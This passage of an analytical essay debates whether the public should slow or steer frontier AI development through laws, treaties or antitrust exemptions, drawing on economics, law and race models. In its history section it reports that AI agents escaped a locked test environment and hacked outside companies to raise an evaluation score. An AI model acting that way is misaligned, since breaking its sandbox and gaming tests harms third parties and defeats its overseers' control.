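# Should society collectively slow or steer AI development that private firms drive for profit?

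## What collective moderation of AI would mean

Collective moderation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that an institution acting on behalf of a public slows or steers the technology by law, treaty or another shared procedure. A small number of private companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and compete for customers, investors and staff. The decisions they make under that competition mostly determine how fast the models improve and at which tasks. People outside the companies live with the results but have so far had little say in them. The dispute is over whether they are entitled to a larger say and whether it would be wise for them to claim it.

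Collective moderation means rules that bind even firms that would rather not follow them. A company that slows down on its own initiative is not an example, however welcome the decision, because it can reverse that decision as easily as it made it. Several companies changed their pace for a while in the summer of 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

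### Slowing, pausing, steering and banning

Slowing AI development reduces the rate at which capabilities improve, but need not stop it. In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a small measure of this kind. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable successors (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The measure targets recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, and delays each round by two weeks without preventing it.

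Many people in the field call this "pacing", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as controlling when AIs above a stated capability level come into existence within a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses it to mean making sure that companies take adequate time to align their models (get them to behave as people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Under the first definition a regulator picks a threshold and a date, whereas under Amodei's the date depends on the safety work, so the slowdown could be very short if that work goes quickly.

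A pause is a temporary stop to some kind of AI development. The best-known proposal is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which called for a pause in AI training with a clear time frame. Pausing can be hard to distinguish from slowing. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This seems to be a small pause, since one firm delayed one activity. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented it as part of a case for slowing down and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are compatible because they differ in scope. One company delaying one training run slows the field a little at most, whereas the frontier would stop advancing if every company held back at once.

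Steering changes the kinds of AI that companies build and the uses they build it for, rather than how fast they build it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a draft code of conduct that Microsoft's AI division published for its own models in September 2026. Under the code's four rules, a model may not resist correction or shutdown, widen its own task without permission, take up goals that nobody gave it, or conceal its reasoning from human auditors. None of the rules limits how capable a model may become or how soon. This code is one company's own policy, but a statute with the same rules would be collective steering.

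A ban prohibits a kind of AI outright. In the superintelligence statement of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. The prohibition would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, so one could fairly describe it as a pause with conditions in place of an end date. It would cover only superintelligence. Dean Ball and other critics objected that the statement gave no details of how anyone would carry out such a moratorium, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

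### Who might do the deciding

A national legislature is the obvious body to moderate AI collectively. Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's), speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that pacing would involve blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The US Congress had passed no such law by the autumn of 2026. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress in September as divided and inactive on the subject. Individual states have taken the lead instead.

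Executive agencies can move faster, and in the United States they already have. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration restricted frontier systems in June and July 2026 and released them selectively. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model and split it into restricted tiers. These interventions governed who could use finished models, not how quickly companies trained new ones, and Nolan notes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. Still, they are strong evidence that a government can delay the release of a frontier model.

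States could act together by treaty. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. It gave few other details.

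Firms could also agree among themselves. This may be the quickest route, but it is the hardest to call collective moderation, because executives answer to owners and not to the public. Such agreements could also conflict with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. An agreement that a government authorises and supervises is much closer to a public decision than a private one is.

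The least familiar option is a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose residents by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear from experts, debate the question and make recommendations. Such assemblies usually only advise, so a legislature or ministry would still have to act. An assembly could add a considered judgement about which risks the population is willing to run, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

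### Who builds frontier AI, and with what money

Most frontier models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. According to Ortutay, Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to see because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for the research and development of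 future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and deals to lease chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count. At the third quarter's rate, $475 billion is about seven years of revenue. Anthropic owes much of this money even if its customers use little, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told prospective investors. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, so the pressure to grow comes from future bills rather than a current shortage of cash.

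OpenAI's obligations are even larger. In April 2026, the research firm PitchBook (2026) put the company's revenue at roughly $2 billion a month and its infrastructure commitments at over $1.15 trillion. One contract, with Oracle, requires the company to pay $60 billion a year from 2027.

A public that votes to slow AI would be voting partly on its own savings, because investors in public stock markets now bear part of the financial risk of AI development. SpaceX raised a record of about $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic broke that record on 19 November with $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in June that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026),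 and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth depends on those shares.

"For profit" is an incomplete description of Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This legal form lets directors put caution ahead of earnings but does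 not specify when they should.

### From a fringe proposal to a company policy

The argument for slowing down began outside the companies. In 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published an essay on slowing AI, and the pause letter followed in March 2023. Amodei later wrote that the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 drew over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. A poll released alongside it found that about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. Developers joined the debate in 2026, when Anthropic called for its global mechanism on 4 June. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked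 into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

In September Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details still needed work. Two days after the call, President Trump refused, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar attributes the refusal to competition with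 China and a preference for minimal regulation. Trump did not refuse all oversight, and later that month companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved its next pretraining run from November to January, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, which suggests investors did not see the six-week delay as a disaster, although one day's trading in a stock that had listed eleven days earlier is weak evidence.

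### Entitlement and wisdom

People often confuse two disagreements in this debate. The first is about whether the public has the right to limit what private firms build with their own money. The second is about whether using that right, if it exists, would do more good than harm.

Whether slowing AI is wise and who has the right to impose a slowdown are separate questions. Someone may hold that a legislature has every right to halt frontier training but that doing so would be a blunder, because a less careful country would take the lead. Someone else may think a slowdown would be excellent for the world and still doubt that one country's parliament, or five chief executives, may impose it on everybody. Trump's remark about winning bears only on whether a slowdown is wise, since a public can be entitled to slow down even if it loses the race as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues write almost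 entirely about authority. They don't call for a slowdown, but ask who has the authority to stop a frontier system and who answers for letting it proceed. The superintelligence statement combines both questions in its conditions for lifting the ban, since scientific consensus bears on whether going ahead is wise, and public buy-in on whether anyone has the right to do so on everyone's behalf.

Whether collective moderation is feasible is mostly part of the question of whether it is wise, because a rule that nobody can enforce is rarely worth adopting. But if nobody can change the pace of AI at all, there is no point in debating whether society would be wise to change it or entitled to do so.

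There are four broad positions. Supporters of collective moderation argue that human arrangements set the market's pace, that firms' motives are a reason to distrust their judgement of that pace, and that the public therefore may and should set limits. Defenders of markets and courts reply that competition and liability for harm correct mistakes better than any central decision about speed. Technological determinists think society has no real choice, because human decisions cannot much alter the technology's course. Those who would steer AI rather than slow it want the public to decide what kinds of AI get built and for whom, but not how fast.

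## The argument that the market's pace is not a natural fact

Critics of a slowdown often say that it would interfere with a technology moving at its own speed. One reply is that AI has no speed of its own, because public rules already help to set it. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. The speed of AI development results, in large part, from laws and policies.
2. What results from laws and policies is open to collective choice.
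3. So leaving the pace alone is itself a collective choice, and it needs a justification.

The first premise needs the words "in large part" because the pace also depends on facts that no legislature decided, such as how well neural networks learn from more data and how finely a factory can etch a chip. The premise is only that a different and quite ordinary set of laws would have produced a noticeably different speed. The step to the conclusion needs a further premise, that inaction requires a justification when a great deal depends on it. Societies leave alone many things they could regulate, such as how fast fashions in chess openings change, and nobody owes an explanation for that. The speed of AI easily meets the condition, since both sides of the dispute think a great deal depends on it.

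### Markets as products of law

The historical support comes from nineteenth-century Britain, the usual example of laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) argued that the British state had built the free market deliberately. "There was nothing natural about laissez-faire," he wrote. Cotton, supposedly the model free-trade industry, grew with the help of a ban on imported printed cottons and a subsidy for exports. To create a market in labor, Parliament rewrote the poor laws in 1834 so that hunger would push people into work, and a new central bureaucracy supervised the new system. The technologies of the period also had public help. In a foreword to Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz notes that the US federal government paid for the country's first telegraph line.

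Two decades earlier, the American legal scholar Robert Hale had made an argument that doesn't depend on any one country's history. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) argued that a government protects property by forcing everyone except the owner to leave it alone, even if they would have taken it peacefully. A customer pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids eating them without paying. A factory's revenue depends on the same prohibition, and so does its supply of workers, who need wages because they may not eat other people's food or farm other people's land. Customers and workers can withhold their money or labor in response, and incomes depend on each side's bargaining strength. Since the law helps to determine that strength, Hale concluded, "statesmen cannot avoid interfering with economic matters".

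This applies to AI companies. A trained model is a set of files that anyone holding them could copy for very little. Its developer can charge for access partly because the law punishes people who break into its computers or steal its trade secrets. Courts also reinforce the pressure to grow, because Anthropic's suppliers could sue if it did not pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

The philosophers Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The myth of ownership*, turned the same idea into a claim about fairness. People often judge a tax by how much it takes from their pretax income, as if that income were a fair starting point. But they argue that property is a legal convention, and that the tax system is one of the rules that define it. Nobody could earn a modern salary without a government, or have a government without taxes, so people would not have had their pretax income if the state had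 stayed away. They conclude that one can judge only the whole system of property rights, including taxes. Likewise, the "unregulated" pace of AI development is the pace under one set of rules, so a critic of new rules can't treat it as the pace there would have been without any.

### The rules that already affect AI's speed

Some of these rules govern the inputs to AI development. Developers train models on text and images that other people made. If copyright law requires them to license each work, training costs more and probably takes longer than if they can use the works freely. Data centers need building permits and grid connections, so a slow local authority can delay the computing power for a new model. Governments also speed up AI development through tax breaks, public contracts and research grants.

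Liability law affects how long a company tests a model before releasing it, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to look for faults first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, endorses a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable. The agency would not need a new statute about the pace of AI to do this, but its enforcement might well change that pace.

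Export controls are the closest thing to an open policy on the speed of AI development. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to hold back Chinese developers, so the US government already slows AI deliberately, though in another country.

In several of these cases, the law has no neutral option. When an AI system harms a stranger, either the developer pays or the stranger bears the loss, and a court that declines to intervene leaves the loss with the stranger. Training on authors' work either requires their permission or does not. Lawmakers may never have thought about the speed of AI when they wrote such rules, and each rule may have only a small effect on it, but it is still hard to say how fast AI would develop without the law.

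### Competition law and the agreed slowdown

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, affects the race most directly because it restricts what rivals may do to end it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification. A joint pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore find it illegal per se, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

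The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can count on the others. A binding agreement would solve that problem but carry a high legal risk. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, which would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. To last, a pause needs commitments, notifications, verification and penalties, but these would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

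The companies could not rely on safety as a defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by its members, arguing that competition would produce inferior work and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to warn it that it could face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' proven losses.

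In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least permit them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The complaint also cites as evidence the July statement by lab employees about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

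The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that no public body approved. They do not object if a company slows down by itself. Huamani reports that they also do not object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. One can therefore accept their whole complaint and still support collective moderation by law. Felstead points out that if a statute ordered developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

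The exemption has found few supporters. Some senators tried to add one to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out new competitors, to judge by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. At the other end of the political spectrum, Hanley and Rao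 (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington.

Antitrust specialists are calmer but mostly agree. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of experts whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead. The panel was hand-picked, so its majority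 is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The history of sham safety standards is a better reason to refuse an exemption, since a company protecting its lead would ask for the same waiver as one worried about its models.

Antitrust law requires companies to choose their speeds independently, and competition then favors going fast, though the law doesn't order anyone to race. Polanyi saw the general pattern in the history of antitrust law, where liberals who wanted competitive markets had to ask the state to forbid agreements on prices and output, because complete freedom of contract would allow them. A competitive race is therefore partly a product of law, and AI companies would be freer to slow down together if the government withdrew.

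Even with an exemption, the labs might not slow down much. No lab paused after the open letter of March 2023, and Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. An exemption would not remove that doubt. In the autumn of 2026, the US government kept a rule that discourages private agreements to slow down, while the president rejected a public slowdown. Each decision may be right, but the dispute at least shows that together they amount to a policy on the pace of AI, which the people responsible can reasonably be asked to defend.

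### A 10% slowdown and a 10% speed-up

Someone could accept all this and still think the present pace is about right. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a check for this kind of belief. They were writing about technologies that might raise human intelligence, and suspected that many objections came from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are merely because they are that way. Under their test, anyone who rejects a change in one direction considers whether the opposite change would be good. If that would be bad too, the objector should explain why the present level is best. When a quantity could take many values, few of them can be local optima, meaning points from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be surprising if the actual value happened to be one of them.

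The pace of AI is a quantity of this kind. Felstead reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. With 10% fewer doublings a year, the length would grow about 6.5-fold, and with 10% more, about 9.8-fold. An opponent of the slowdown who thinks 6.5 would be worse than 8 should also say whether 9.8 would be better. If it would, the opponent has a reason to want speed, perhaps the hope of earlier cures for disease, and should favor public subsidies for going faster than the market does. If it would not, the opponent needs to explain why eightfold growth is the right amount.

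Opponents of a slowdown have respectable answers. A slowdown has drawbacks of its own, such as the burden of enforcement and mistakes by regulators, and these could outweigh any gain from a better pace. Opponents could also argue that markets set the pace reliably, because prices draw on knowledge that no official has. Bostrom and Ord accept that defenders of the status quo can often meet the challenge. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they supposed. Supporters of a slowdown face a similar demand, since anyone who proposes 10% should be able to explain why not 5% or 50%.

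Applying the test to AI raises a further difficulty because the status quo keeps moving. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. Someone who thought the pace of 2025 was right must now either support a slowdown to return to it or explain why a much faster pace is also right. They might argue that the rules deserve respect and that the pace should be whatever those rules produce. That position is coherent, but it defends a set of rules rather than any particular pace.

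### Grown orders, prior rights and the appeal to nature

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished made orders, such as armies, which follow somebody's plan, from grown orders, such as languages or systems of market prices, which arise from the actions of many people without anyone designing the whole. A follower of Hayek can grant that law affects the speed of AI but deny that anybody chose that speed. Copyright, liability and planning rules accumulated over centuries for other purposes, and calling their joint effect a "choice" makes it sound as if someone decided on it.

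Liberal writers held that the free market had grown naturally and that its enemies had then planned the restrictions on it. Polanyi argued the reverse: "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." Factory inspection, for example, came to Britain in 1833, Prussia in 1853, France in 1874 and Austria in 1883, under governments with very little in common politically. That looks more like a series of practical responses to the same problem than a conspiracy against markets. Classical liberals disagree, and *Down with Karl Polanyi*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, attacks the claim that the nineteenth-century state engineered the market economy. The argument about AI doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because law can be a large cause of AI's pace even if the state did not invent markets.

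Frontier AI also fits poorly with Hayek's idea of a grown order, one that nobody designed. A few companies do most of the work, and each is a made order with a budget and a schedule. Anthropic's management, for example, could decide to delay a training run. Hayek's distinction does correct the argument's wording, because an outcome that nobody intended is not a choice in the ordinary sense, although keeping the rules after learning what they do is closer to one.

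A different objection comes from followers of John Locke, who hold that people have rights to what they make and acquire before any state exists, and that governments protect these rights but don't create them. On this view, a company that trains a model on its own computers is using its own property, and anyone who wants to stop it must justify the interference. Libertarians answer Murphy and Nagel along these lines, as in Mises Wire's *Yes, Taxation Is Theft*. *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* takes a middle position. It argues that property is partly conventional, so taxes as such infringe no one's entitlements, but that excessive taxes overstep limits set by the moral reasons for having property at all.

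Prior rights, if they exist, would limit what a public may do, but they would not protect the present pace. The public might have to show a real danger before it stopped a training run, or compensate the owners afterwards. But a right to use one's computers does not obviously include a right to expose strangers to serious risks without their consent, and those strangers would have prior rights too. The right to use one's computers also seems to include a right to leave them idle, and to agree with other owners to do the same. A consistent Lockean should therefore object to competition law, which can forbid such agreements, at least as strongly as to a slowdown, and could hardly treat the race under that law as the result of free ownership alone.

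The last objection, usually traced to John Stuart Mill's essay "Nature", is that being natural would not make a process good or exempt it from interference. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. If naturalness has no moral weight, proving that the market's pace is not natural seems to achieve very little. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* makes a similar complaint about Murphy and Nagel. It argues that whether property is a natural right is irrelevant to their conclusion about income. Their conclusion is supported by the point that nobody can say what the fruits of a person's labor are without social and legal rules for bargaining and pricing.

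This objection is correct, and it changes which premise matters. If a government could vaccinate its people against smallpox and declines to, it has made a choice, even though no law created the disease. Inaction is a choice whenever action is possible, whatever caused the situation. The conclusion therefore still follows without the first premise, provided that a society can alter the pace of AI, which technological determinists deny. The history and the legal examples are still useful, but mainly as evidence that changing the rules changes the pace of development.

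The argument also removes any presumption in favor of the market's pace, so people who defend that pace have to give reasons, as others do. But it gives no reason to go slower. Hale wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it", and the same is true of calling a pace artificial. A government that thought AI was arriving too late could use the same argument to justify subsidies, faster permits and weaker copyright. Anyone who wants a slowdown must show that something is wrong with the pace companies now choose.

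## The argument from the motives of private firms

Many people who want a slowdown begin with who chooses the present pace. A company that releases a model early wins customers and investors, while the losses from a disaster would fall mostly on people who never dealt with the company. The argument runs:

1. A company developing frontier AI keeps much of the gain from speed and bears only part of the harm that speed may cause.
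2. People in that position tend to take more risk than is best for everyone affected, and often come to believe that the risk is small.
3. So a company's judgement that its pace is safe deserves less trust than the same judgement from someone with nothing to gain.

The argument doesn't depend on executives being greedy or dishonest, because a manager who correctly adds up the company's own gains and losses will still choose the pace that suits the company. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, specifically how much of the harm falls outside the company and whether much of the benefit of speed does too.

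### What an interest does to a claim

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Bakers profit when customers believe their bread is fresh, and it usually is. If a company publishes tests showing that its model is safe, a critic has to find fault with the tests rather than point to the company's revenue.

Often, though, nobody outside the company can repeat its tests, so the company's word is the evidence. Its interest in the result affects how strong that evidence is. Suppose that half of all new models are safe, and that a neutral tester approves 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A model this tester approves has about a 90% chance of being safe. If a company also approves 95% of the safe models but, under pressure to ship, approves 60% of the unsafe ones, a model it approves has only a 61% chance of being safe. Its approval is weak evidence even if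 the company isn't lying. Its rejection is much stronger evidence, because it rarely rejects a safe model. A model the company rejects has an 89% chance of being unsafe, close to the 95% chance for a model the neutral tester rejects.

Adam Smith relied on merchants to supply goods but distrusted their advice on legislation. Lemieux's *Reminder on Adam Smith and Businessmen* quotes *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Smith asks readers to give any law that merchants propose "the most suspicious attention", since it comes from people "whose interest is never exactly the same with that of the public". Smith's warning applies to companies that ask for a slowdown as well as those that resist one. A developer that calls its own technology dangerous seems to speak against its interest, so its claim should count for a lot, but it should count for less if the law the developer proposes would also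 keep out new competitors.

### When profit serves the public

Adam Smith observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of "regard to their own interest", so self-interest can produce good outcomes. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, accepts that this holds for bread but doubts that it holds for superintelligence. Self-interest works in the bread market partly because customers can taste a loaf before they buy another. A bad loaf also mostly harms the person who bought it, the bakery can afford to compensate that person, and a rival that cuts spending on hygiene soon loses customers.

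Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, examined how far AI meets conditions like these in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They concluded that AI companies have the usual incentives to take care, but that these incentives appear weaker than in other industries.

Buyers of AI know little about its safety. Airline passengers cannot evaluate flight software either, but with AI, even a model's developers struggle to explain its decisions. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but this works much less well when failures may be irreversible.

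Much of the harm is also a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. A seller that cares only about profit has no reason to prevent such harm unless the law or its reputation gives it one. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the danger extended to pedestrians as well as customers. Some externalities are easy to deal with. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery, whose neighbors can bargain with it, perhaps for free bread. Controlling air pollution across a city takes a government, and controlling global pollution takes agreement among many governments. Harm that arrives years later is even harder to deal with, because politicians gain little by preventing it. The risk of an AI catastrophe is global and delayed, and experts disagree about how large it is.

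Courts can put a price on harm by making companies pay for it afterwards, but a company can pay only what it has. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophes. A firm is judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, and even very rich AI companies may be judgment-proof. Anthropic's market value, for example, reflects what investors expect of its future, so much of it would vanish in a disaster that led victims to sue.

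The remaining condition is that rivals cannot gain by cutting safety. Drug companies also race to market, but they do not usually compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety a drug company needs to compete. When they wrote, few rules were specific to AI.

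Their analysis assumes that a company cares only about profit, though they say they do not believe this. Employees also want to avoid doing harm, and treating companies as if they sought only profit may help make that true. The warning is fair, but good intentions do not give buyers information about a model's faults or add to the money available for victims.

### A release worth $10 billion

An invented example shows how the best choice for a company can differ from the best choice for society. A developer earns $10 billion more by releasing a model now than by testing it for a year first. The model could cause a disaster costing $2 trillion, and testing would cut the chance of that disaster from 2% to 1%. The developer can pay at most $200 billion in damages.

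Waiting would save the developer $2 billion in expected damages (1% of $200 billion). That is less than the $10 billion cost of waiting, so the developer releases. Society would do better if the developer waited, because waiting would save society $20 billion (1% of $2 trillion), which is more than the cost. Even though the developer has estimated the risk correctly and expects to lose everything it has if the worst happens, it would wait only if it could pay more than $1 trillion in damages.

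Competition widens the gap between what a developer gains from early release and what society gains. If a year's delay would let a rival take the market, early release might be worth $50 billion to the developer instead of $10 billion. Society would gain very little of the extra $40 billion, because most of it would be revenue that would otherwise have gone to the rival.

### Races between developers

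*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. A team does not care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

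When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × s × e/μ. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins. With n equal teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(e × n). If the formula gives more than 1, they take full precautions.

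With μ at 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster. The two bitter rivals also harm themselves. Each wins half the time when their safety levels match, so an agreement to take full precautions would double each one's chance of building a successful AI.

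In this model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it, yet rivalry alone is enough to make teams careless. This is a reason to doubt that AI executives will be careful just because they live in the world they endanger.

Information increases the risk from 50% to 67% when the two bitter rivals both know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes few precautions if its lead is narrow. This resembles the situation of frontier developers, who publish benchmark scores and are close in capability. Adding competitors has a less consistent effect. It can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom win.

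The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one finish line and one prize, whereas AI companies have so far overtaken each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that such a race may never end, and that in many industries latecomers do better than pioneers because they learn from the pioneers' mistakes. If being first were worth little, companies would have little reason to cut back on safety.

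They describe the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. To cooperate here means to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Let p be a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. The company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

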